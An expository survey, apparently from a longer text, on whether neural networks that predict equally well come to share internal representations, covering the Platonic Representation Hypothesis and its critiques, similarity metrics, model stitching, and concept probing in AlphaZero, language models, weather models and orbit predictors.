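Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give an example of networks with the same output but different hidden layers. They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Any hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture by plotting its activity at each pixel, as *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) explains.

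Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing which ones to develop. Kumar and colleagues trained new networks to copy three of these pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. The new networks reproduced the pictures perfectly or almost perfectly, but their hidden units were very different. Hidden units in the Picbreeder networks often correspond to recognizable parts, such as the features of a face. Those in the new butterfly network had no such order and lacked the butterfly's symmetry, and the new apple network represented the stem and the body as one thing.

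Changing a single weight in a Picbreeder network tends to alter the picture in a meaningful way, while doing so in a copy tends to produce incoherent changes, such as a butterfly with mismatched wings. Kumar and colleagues call the copies' internals "fractured entangled representations" because they split one concept into unrelated pieces and mix different concepts together. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that more orderly representations help a network learn new things without losing what it can already do.

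These networks are tiny, and each produces only one picture, so they may be a poor guide to networks trained on billions of varied examples. The Picbreeder networks also had a different history, since their ancestors produced many other pictures and people selected those that looked promising. Representing the wings as a unit that could change might help a network that must produce many butterflies, but it doesn't help one that must produce a single picture.

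The example doesn't contradict the theorems about natural latents. Neither network has any uncertainty about the picture, so the two halves of the butterfly share no information in the technical sense, and the theorems guarantee only a constant. Every hidden unit in both networks is also a function of the pixel's coordinates, however fractured the representation is. If a hidden layer preserves those coordinates, there is therefore always a mapping from it to the other network's hidden units, but whether a simple mapping exists is a harder question.

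## Whether models grow more alike as they improve

Since 2024, researchers have compared hundreds of trained models to find out how much ordinary networks differ inside and whether the differences shrink as networks improve. Examples built to show that networks with matching outputs can differ inside don't answer either question. Few of the comparisons hold predictions equal, as the theorems do. Most relate similarity to accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy makes models alike or whether accurate models have more of their data, architecture and training objective in common.

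### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows. According to the hypothesis, vision models and language models both recover more of the world behind this data as they grow, and so come to represent that world in the same way.

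Huh and colleagues proposed three causes:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do more have less room to differ.
- **More capacity.** If a best representation exists, larger networks can get closer to it, so two large networks are more likely to end up near the same one.
- **Simplicity.** Training tends to favour simple solutions, and more strongly in larger networks, which discourages elaborate solutions peculiar to one network.

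Only the first cause links ability to similarity directly. The second requires the networks' objectives to have similar optimal solutions. The third depends on how people build and train networks, so a very different kind of predictor might not have the same bias.

They also worked out where convergence would end in an idealized case. A network receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some paired at random, and learns to tell the two kinds apart using the dot product of their representations. The ideal dot product is the logarithm of how many times as often the two observations occur together as chance predicts, plus a constant. For example, if a kettle and steam each appear in 1% of moments and together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. If each event has exactly one picture and one description,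 these frequencies are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so an ideal vision network and an ideal language network would have the same dot products, up to a constant.

This result assumes a common objective and identical statistics, so it doesn't show that accuracy alone is enough to make models alike. Real pictures and descriptions also contain different information. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of input share limits how similar their representations can become. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, accepts the mathematics but disputes the reference to Plato, arguing that models converge only on a statistic about which things occur together in the data.

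### Counting shared neighbours

To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest other pairs in each model's representation and counted how many appeared in both lists. The score is the average share of neighbours in common, from 0 to 1.

Here is an invented example with five items and one neighbour each:

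| Item | Nearest picture in the vision model | Nearest caption in the language model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat | cat | yes |
| cat | dog | dog | yes |
| whale | ship | dog | no |
| ship | whale | truck | no |
| truck | ship | ship | yes |

The vision model puts the whale next to the ship, perhaps because both pictures are mostly blue water, while the language model puts it next to another animal. Three of the five neighbours match, so the score is 0.6. Neighbours chosen at random would match a quarter of the time.

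The first test covered 78 vision models. Those that could solve more of 19 image-classification tasks were also more similar to each other. But this may be partly because the more capable models had similar designs and training data. Seventeen of the 78 were transformers, while nearly all the others were smaller networks of an older design, many of which were trained on synthetic images.

The second test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models. This is stronger evidence because the two groups learned from different kinds of data. The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average, though chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score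 of 1 was noise or a real difference.

The score depends on nearest neighbours, so it doesn't directly test whether one representation can be mapped onto another. Stretching a single coordinate of a representation a hundredfold is easy to undo, but it may completely change each item's nearest neighbours. Linear identifiability guarantees that some networks with equal predictions have last layers that are exact linear transformations of each other, but even these networks could have a low score.

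### Removing similarity due to chance

Some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

The first is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. It strongly affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items. If two representations of *n* items consist of random numbers in *d* dimensions, their expected CKA is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*). With 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.8 out of 1. The neighbour score has a much lower baseline, *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours, which doesn't depend on width.

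The second reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare, and therefore more chances of a high score. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data:

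1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which picture, using the same shuffle in every layer. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest. Repeat this many times.
3. Find a threshold that the shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Set any real score at or below the threshold to 0. Otherwise, the calibrated score is (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), so a perfect score is still 1.

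The five items above can be shuffled in 120 ways. At least three neighbours match in 22 of these, so chance alone gives a score of at least 0.6 in 18% of cases. The threshold is 0.8, and the calibrated score is 0. Five items are too few to show that these two models have anything in common.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original Wikipedia data. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. Other measures of global structure also lost their trends, but the neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly had the same items close together, but the distances between neighbours didn't become more alike. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks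 converge only on local neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global measure that, like the neighbour score, ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items with links of the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that the two models share. Even after calibration, more capable models generally shared more links.

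They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. A 1% difference in relative length reduces a link's weight to about 37% at their moderate setting and almost to zero at their strictest. As the test became stricter, the similarity fell and its rise with capability flattened. On this evidence, models converge on which items are related across the whole data set, but much less on how far apart those items are.

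### Coarse and fine agreement

All these results used about a thousand items. In a set that small, a picture of a car may have another car as its neighbour in both models simply because there are few cars to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. With that many candidates, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

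The score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million when ten neighbours were compared, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when only one was. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the size of the set doesn't explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of items, the score between vision and language models stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original result seems to be about broad categories.

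On a set of pictures in 1,000 categories, the similarity between vision and language models rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. Measured by CKA, which depends mainly on the few largest differences between items, it reached 83–92% of the similarity between two vision models. It reached 51–58% on a measure that ranks all the distances between items.

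This pattern fits the theory of natural latents reasonably well. Either a picture or a caption can show that something is a car, so that concept is redundant. The exact pose is usually visible only in the picture, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a language model represents it. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, since very detailed captions didn't close the gap. The two kinds of model may contain much of the same information but arrange it differently, in which case a mapping between them could exist despite a low neighbour score.

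Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It didn't when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and general knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity scores worse than the newer models' average did. The trend partially continued when they measured ability by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text or by HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. These measures are closer to predictive accuracy, which matters for comparing two predictors, but many recent models already score near the top on them.

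Huh and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, though Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, for discussing their disagreements openly. Huh and colleagues had left open whether the limit set by differences in information would matter in practice.

A later study, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026), found partial support for the trend by comparing 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its similarity to DINOv3 was 0.46. It was 0.66 with careful captions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to about a tenth of their length. Skill at mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with similarity. The highest similarity scores between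 vision and language models were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they don't show that the models agree on fine detail.

The effect of captions also means that a score depends partly on the test data, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Training matters as well as size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text model with 109 million parameters that scored 0.184 against vision models, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. The small model had a different objective and learned from the texts that accompany 940 million web images. Greater size can't explain its higher score, but either its objective or its data could.

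### Models of molecules and galaxies

Scientific models allow a test that depends less on pictures and captions from the web. In December 2025, Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. The models' inputs included strings of symbols, graphs of chemical bonds and the positions of atoms in space. On structures similar to their training data, the best models had closely matching representations, while weaker ones differed from the best models and from each other. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as their predictions improved.

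This is some of the better evidence that accuracy drives similarity, because it holds across models with different inputs and architectures. But the models predict closely related physical quantities, and their training data come from a limited range of chemistry. On structures very unlike that data, nearly all the models collapsed to representations containing little information. Their similarity there can't come from accuracy. Two predictors will also look alike if both ignore the differences between inputs.

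*The Platonic Universe* (Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' representations of galaxies generally became more similar as the models grew. It compared images with spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. A 2026 version by Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues covered eleven model families and tested how well a linear function of each representation could predict physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass in stars and its rate of star formation. Models that predicted these properties better also had more neighbours in common, but their global structure was not more similar.

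The relationship held even between spectra and images, which have almost no low-level patterns in common. A galaxy's stellar mass affects both, so it is plausibly a concept that can be inferred from either. The researchers didn't retrain any of the models for the comparison, so fitting them to the same astronomical task can't explain the similarity. But larger models were also more accurate, and a study of this kind can't fully separate the effects of size and accuracy.

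### Similar representations, different reasoning

Models can represent a question similarly but answer it in different ways. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the layers before that point and 0.274 in the layers after it.

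Usama and Chang found that, overall, models' representations were less similar on problems that most models solved than on problems that few solved, the opposite of what we would expect if accuracy made models alike. CKA was 0.830 on problems that most of the 14 main models solved and 0.897 on those that few solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models must work in similar ways, while other subjects allow more ways to reach the right answer. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

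These CKA scores were not corrected for chance. Each group contained about 200 problems, while the representations had thousands of dimensions, so width could have raised the scores considerably. The neighbour score is much less sensitive to width and gave the same overall result, 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones. The finding that models with different answers had more similar representations than models with the same answer, 0.951 against 0.906, is less secure because it relies on CKA alone and the number of problems in each group varied.

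The clearest sign that shared architecture makes models alike came from untrained networks. With random weights, the models had an average CKA of 0.864, which fell to 0.612 after training. Their neighbour score fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Training therefore made these models less alike overall, although it may have replaced similarities that came from their design with others that reflect the world. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that overlap in training data and tasks also makes representations more similar.

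A concept can also be present in two models without affecting what either does. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's representation whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. The classifier was correct 66% of the time, barely better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the classifier relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed in one test and 5.5% in another. This suggests that the models made little use of this information, but the test would miss information stored in a more complicated form.

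### Mappings that researchers have built

Model stitching tests for a mapping more directly, by building one. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another by training a simple layer between them. If the combined network works well, the first network's representation must contain the information that the second network's later layers use.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. According to Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi found that they could connect networks trained on different sets of photographs with little loss of performance, and that early layers were easier to interchange than late ones. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues joined networks trained on labelled pictures to networks trained without labels. Merullo and colleagues later connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined system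 could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

Stitching tests for a mapping in one direction, and success may show little about whether the networks share most of their concepts. If the task is to assign one of ten labels, the connecting layer can succeed by passing on only the label, even if the two networks' representations have nothing else in common. Training the connecting layer on the task makes this more likely, because the training rewards correct answers rather than faithful translation.

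In 2022, Moschella and colleagues avoided this training by describing each item using its similarities to a fixed set of reference items instead of its coordinates. Two networks can give an item different coordinates but nearly the same similarities. With this method, a network that had learned to encode English text could work with one that had learned to decode French. The reference items must correspond across the two networks, like entries in a small dictionary.

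In 2025, Jha and colleagues removed the need for a dictionary in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They worked with text embedding models, which turn each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Their method, vec2vec, receives vectors from two models without knowing which texts they represent, and none of the texts need be the same. It learns to translate both sets of vectors into a common space and from there into either model's space. Three requirements guide the training:

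- A separate network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones in the target space.
- Translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original.
- Vectors that are close together before translation should stay close afterwards.

For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and unrelated vectors usually score near 0. Jha and colleagues could also match each of more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to its counterpart. The translations kept enough meaning to classify the original documents and infer some of their contents.

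People can therefore find a mapping between these models without knowing what any vector means. The method used only the overall arrangement of the vectors, so it would have failed if each model had arranged texts in its own unrelated way. But besides their accuracy, the models share the transformer architecture, training data drawn largely from text on the web, and objectives that reward placing related texts close together. The result therefore can't show that a predictor built and trained differently would arrange its concepts in the same way. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts to match pictures with words without paired examples have so far succeeded only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 categories.

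## Stronger predictors compared with people and with established theory

When models are compared with each other, one is rarely clearly weaker, and most of them learned from material that people made. A closer test of the question is to look for people's concepts inside a system that predicts better than they do, or for an established theory's concepts inside a system that matches it. Researchers have done this with chess, reading, vision, weather and planetary orbits. Only the orbit study compares two predictors that make nearly the same predictions.

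### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead. The network never saw a human game, so shared training data can't explain any human concepts inside it.

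McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts with linear probes, which estimate a concept's value from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. The concepts included the parts of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a chess engine with human chess knowledge written into it, and 116 others, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The researchers trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on new ones.

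A mapping from the network to these concepts is certain to exist, because the network's input is the whole board and each concept is a function of the board. No layer can contain more information about a concept than the input does, so the probes measure whether the network's computation makes a concept easy to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared each layer with the raw input and with an untrained network.

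Many concepts became much easier to read from AlphaZero's network as training progressed. In a longer version of the paper by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), the probes accounted for over 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score, which sums up who is ahead, after ten layers. The researchers also fitted AlphaZero's expected result to the difference in the number of each kind of piece. The resulting piece values approached those that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. AlphaZero's input lists each kind of piece separately, but AlphaZero had to learn what the pieces were worth.

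AlphaZero's and Stockfish's evaluations of who is ahead sometimes differ because the engines divide the work differently between search and evaluation. In all 12 positions where the probe's estimate most exceeded Stockfish's score in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore an exchange in progress because its search plays the exchange out before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

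One concept, Stockfish's measure of threats, became easier and then harder to find in AlphaZero as it improved. Probes could still accurately detect some specific threats, such as checkmate on the opponent's next move. Stockfish's measure combines many threats using weights that its programmers chose. AlphaZero may recognize the same threats but weigh them differently, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe misses.

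Equally strong predictors can make different predictions. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of four AlphaZero training runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different one. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

### Decodable concepts and concepts in use

A concept is decodable if someone can read it from a network's activity, and in use if the network's output depends on it. A network could compute a concept in one layer without using it in the next, and a probe on the earlier layer would still detect it.

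Probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last shared layer. This score adjusts the value of the pieces for the combination on the board. When McGrath and colleagues fitted the expected result to six Stockfish concepts, imbalance had a weight close to zero, while material, king safety and mobility had substantial weights. AlphaZero may use imbalance to compute something else, or the information may be a by-product.

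These weights are only correlations. Suppose the network stored a different feature that matched a concept in 90% of positions. A probe for the concept would be right 90% of the time even if the network never computed the concept itself.

Changing the concept and watching the output is a better test, but in chess it is hard to change one concept alone. A pinned queen shields its king from an attacker, so moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check and changes two concepts at once. Researchers can change the network's internal activity instead, but this may create a combination that never occurs in real play and produce a meaningless output.

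Games provide some independent evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept of material. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps evaluated material poorly in complex positions, while the version at 32,000 steps evaluated it well. The later version won all 100 games between them. AlphaZero's expected results also came to depend much more on material around the same time.

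Even a sophisticated computation may not determine what a network does. The 2025 paper *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a chess network whose learned preferences override the results of its lookahead.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes recognized six human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. But late layers need to keep only what determines the output, so the concepts could be harder to detect there even if the network had used all six earlier.

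Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Accuracy for knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away, fell from 84% to 72%. They took this as a sign of memorized patterns. But the network plays Chess960 much worse, at close to amateur level, so it is no longer clearly the stronger predictor there. Their data included only 40 Chess960 positions per concept.

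### Chess concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find a direction.** AlphaZero's search produces a best line of play and some weaker ones. The method looks for a direction in the network's activity, involving as few units as possible, along which the best line scores at least as high as the weaker ones at each step.
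2. **Check that it can be taught.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chooses the final version's move in positions that show the concept, trains on some of these positions. The researchers then test it on others. Choosing suitable students for this step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
3. **Check that it is new.** The direction must be easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

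Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is treated as one observation, however, this split implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

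The study had no control group that tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Studying the solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think players this experienced are less susceptible to this. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero.

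In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination was unfamiliar. Some concepts that seem unique to AlphaZero may therefore be new combinations of human ones.

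The theorems guarantee only that the weaker predictor's concept can be recovered from the stronger one's latents, so they don't establish whether grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero. The experiment suggests that grandmasters can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts from a few examples. It doesn't show how many of the concepts they can learn, because the researchers kept only those that another version of AlphaZero had been able to learn. The test of novelty also depends on which positions occur in human games, so it may count ideas as new when people know them but seldom play them.

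An earlier version by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also tested whether AlphaZero used concepts, by amplifying their directions inside the network.

### Language models and reading times

People slow down when reading words they don't expect. Psychologists model this with surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* bits for a word that a predictor gave probability *p*. If a language model's surprisals track reading times well, its predictions may resemble those of readers. For years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better.

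Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for large models, with the larger ones predicting the text better and the reading times worse. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people reading ten stories, and the other from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. For each model, they measured how much its surprisals improved a statistical model of reading times that already included factors such as word length. The result held in every family and on both sets.

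The larger models underestimated how long people spend reading names especially. Suppose the word "Kasparov" follows "Garry" in a story. A small model might give it a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal, and a large one 1 in 4, or 2 bits. If each bit slowed reading by 4 milliseconds, the small model would predict a delay of 40 milliseconds and the large one 8. Someone who doesn't follow chess might pause for 35 milliseconds, which is closer to the small model's prediction.

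The 2024 study *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* supports this explanation. Across four model families and four sets of reading data, the effect of size was strongest for the rarest words, which larger models predicted too accurately to match human reading times. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) also found that the match with reading times usually peaked after a model had seen about two billion tokens and then declined. A partly trained model is like Bob before he sees his extra coin flips, so it makes sense that its predictions are closer to those of a reader who has seen less text.

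*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), citing *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), reports that the effect persists when researchers filter the test passages out of the training data. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise simply because the large models saw those passages during training. It also isn't limited to reading times, since a 2025 study of brain scans, *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, found a similar pattern.

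Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue instead that reading times reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous one. A reader usually spends less than a quarter of a second on a word and starts planning the next eye movement before finishing it. That may be too little time to use the full context.

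They tested this on eye movements from 470 people reading 55 short passages. Surprisals based on a word's frequency, or on the word and the one before it, matched reading times best. Using two or more preceding words made the match progressively worse. They then tracked ten language models through training. In almost all cases, a model matched reading times best when its predictions were most like these simple statistics.

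On this account, reading times reveal only a person's quick first guess. The same reader might predict much better if asked to stop and guess the next word. So a language model that fits reading times badly could still share many concepts with the reader's slower understanding.

These studies don't measure readers' probabilities directly. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) proves that for any pattern of reading difficulty, one can construct a language model whose surprisals reproduce it exactly. Inferring people's predictions from reading times therefore requires further assumptions about the language model.

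The large models and the readers differ on rare words, so the theorems that assume equal predictions don't apply to them. A simple correction recovers part of what the large models' surprisals miss. Michaelov and Levy cite a 2025 result by Oh and Schuler in which adding the frequencies of words and word pairs improved the match with readers, more so for models that predicted text better. But these studies test only a model's output probabilities. A large model's hidden layers might still represent what an ordinary reader would expect, even if that has little effect on its predictions.

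### Image models and the visual cortex

Early neural networks optimized for recognizing objects also predicted activity in the higher visual cortex of primates, which made them promising models of the primate brain. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reports that newer networks match inferotemporal cortex, a region important for recognizing objects, less well, even though they recognize objects better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues that the match between image models and primate vision is levelling off or getting worse.

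This is weaker evidence about shared concepts than it may seem. Accurate labelling of photographs doesn't show that a network makes the same predictions as a monkey about anything. Monkeys use vision to climb, find food and recognize each other, so much of their neural activity may have nothing to do with the labels. Researchers usually look for a linear map from a network's units to recorded neurons. A poor fit could mean that the network lacks the information or that extracting it requires a nonlinear map.

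### Physical features in a weather model

Neural networks now forecast the weather without being given the equations of the atmosphere. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, learned from records of past weather. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to GraphCast's intermediate layers and found features that correspond to recognizable physical patterns. A 2026 study of tropical cyclones in GraphCast compared 3,589 such features with attributes of the storms.

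Meteorologists already had the concept of a cyclone, and an autoencoder can apparently find something close to it in GraphCast without labels. But GraphCast's input includes wind and pressure, which forecasters use to identify cyclones. As with chess, one could compute the concept from the input, so a feature that matches it may partly repeat what the network received.

*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) says it is still unclear whether weather models learn reusable physical concepts or rely on correlations spread across the whole network. It also argues that a standard sparse autoencoder can merge several physical mechanisms into one feature because it uses the same simple form for all of them. An apparent concept may therefore result partly from the method used to look for it.

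### Accurate orbits without Newton's force law

Predicting planetary orbits comes closest to the situation in the theorems. Newton's theory predicts ordinary orbits almost perfectly, so a network that predicts them accurately must make nearly the same predictions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether such a network had learned Newtonian mechanics.

To test how a trained network extends a small amount of new information, the researchers gave their orbit-predicting network a few examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that already organized its predictions around force should learn this task easily and apply it correctly to new orbits. But when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted this network's answers, they got a nonsensical one instead of Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square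 of the distance.

Yet a short calculation can recover most of Newton's concept from accurate predictions. A planet's acceleration can be found from its positions on three successive days. It is the sum of the first and third positions minus twice the second, all divided by the square of the time step. This acceleration equals the force on the planet divided by its mass. It is 5.93 millimetres per second squared towards the Sun for the Earth, and 2.55 for Mars, which is 1.52 times as far away. The value for Mars is 43% of the Earth's, and 1/1.52² is also 0.43, so the force per unit mass follows the inverse-square law.

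The force also depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. The mass, like the density of the ether, can't be recovered from the observables the two predictors share. But the mass stays constant along an orbit, so it doesn't hide how the force changes with distance.

The central theorem leads to the same conclusion. Either half of an orbit determines the whole orbit and the strength of the Sun's pull. If the network's state after the first half is enough to predict the second half accurately, that state must also determine both, and therefore the acceleration at every point. The test shows that the network didn't readily use this information as Newton's theory does, but it doesn't show that the information was missing.

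Small errors in the predicted positions can make the calculation much harder. With positions one day apart, the calculation measures a bend in the Earth's path of only about 44,000 kilometres. If each position is wrong by one part in 10,000 of the distance to the Sun, or 15,000 kilometres, the combined error can reach 60,000 kilometres and hide the acceleration completely. With positions 30 days apart, the same errors change the result by less than 0.2%, although the longer step makes it about 2% too low. The same nearly correct predictions may therefore make a concept easy or hard to recover, depending on the method.

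A predictor can also do well on orbits without using force. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and gave rules for their speeds decades before Newton explained them. Kepler's rules predict where Mars will be next month nearly as well as Newton's theory does. Force becomes much more useful when the same predictor must also handle falling objects, tides or the pull of one planet on another.
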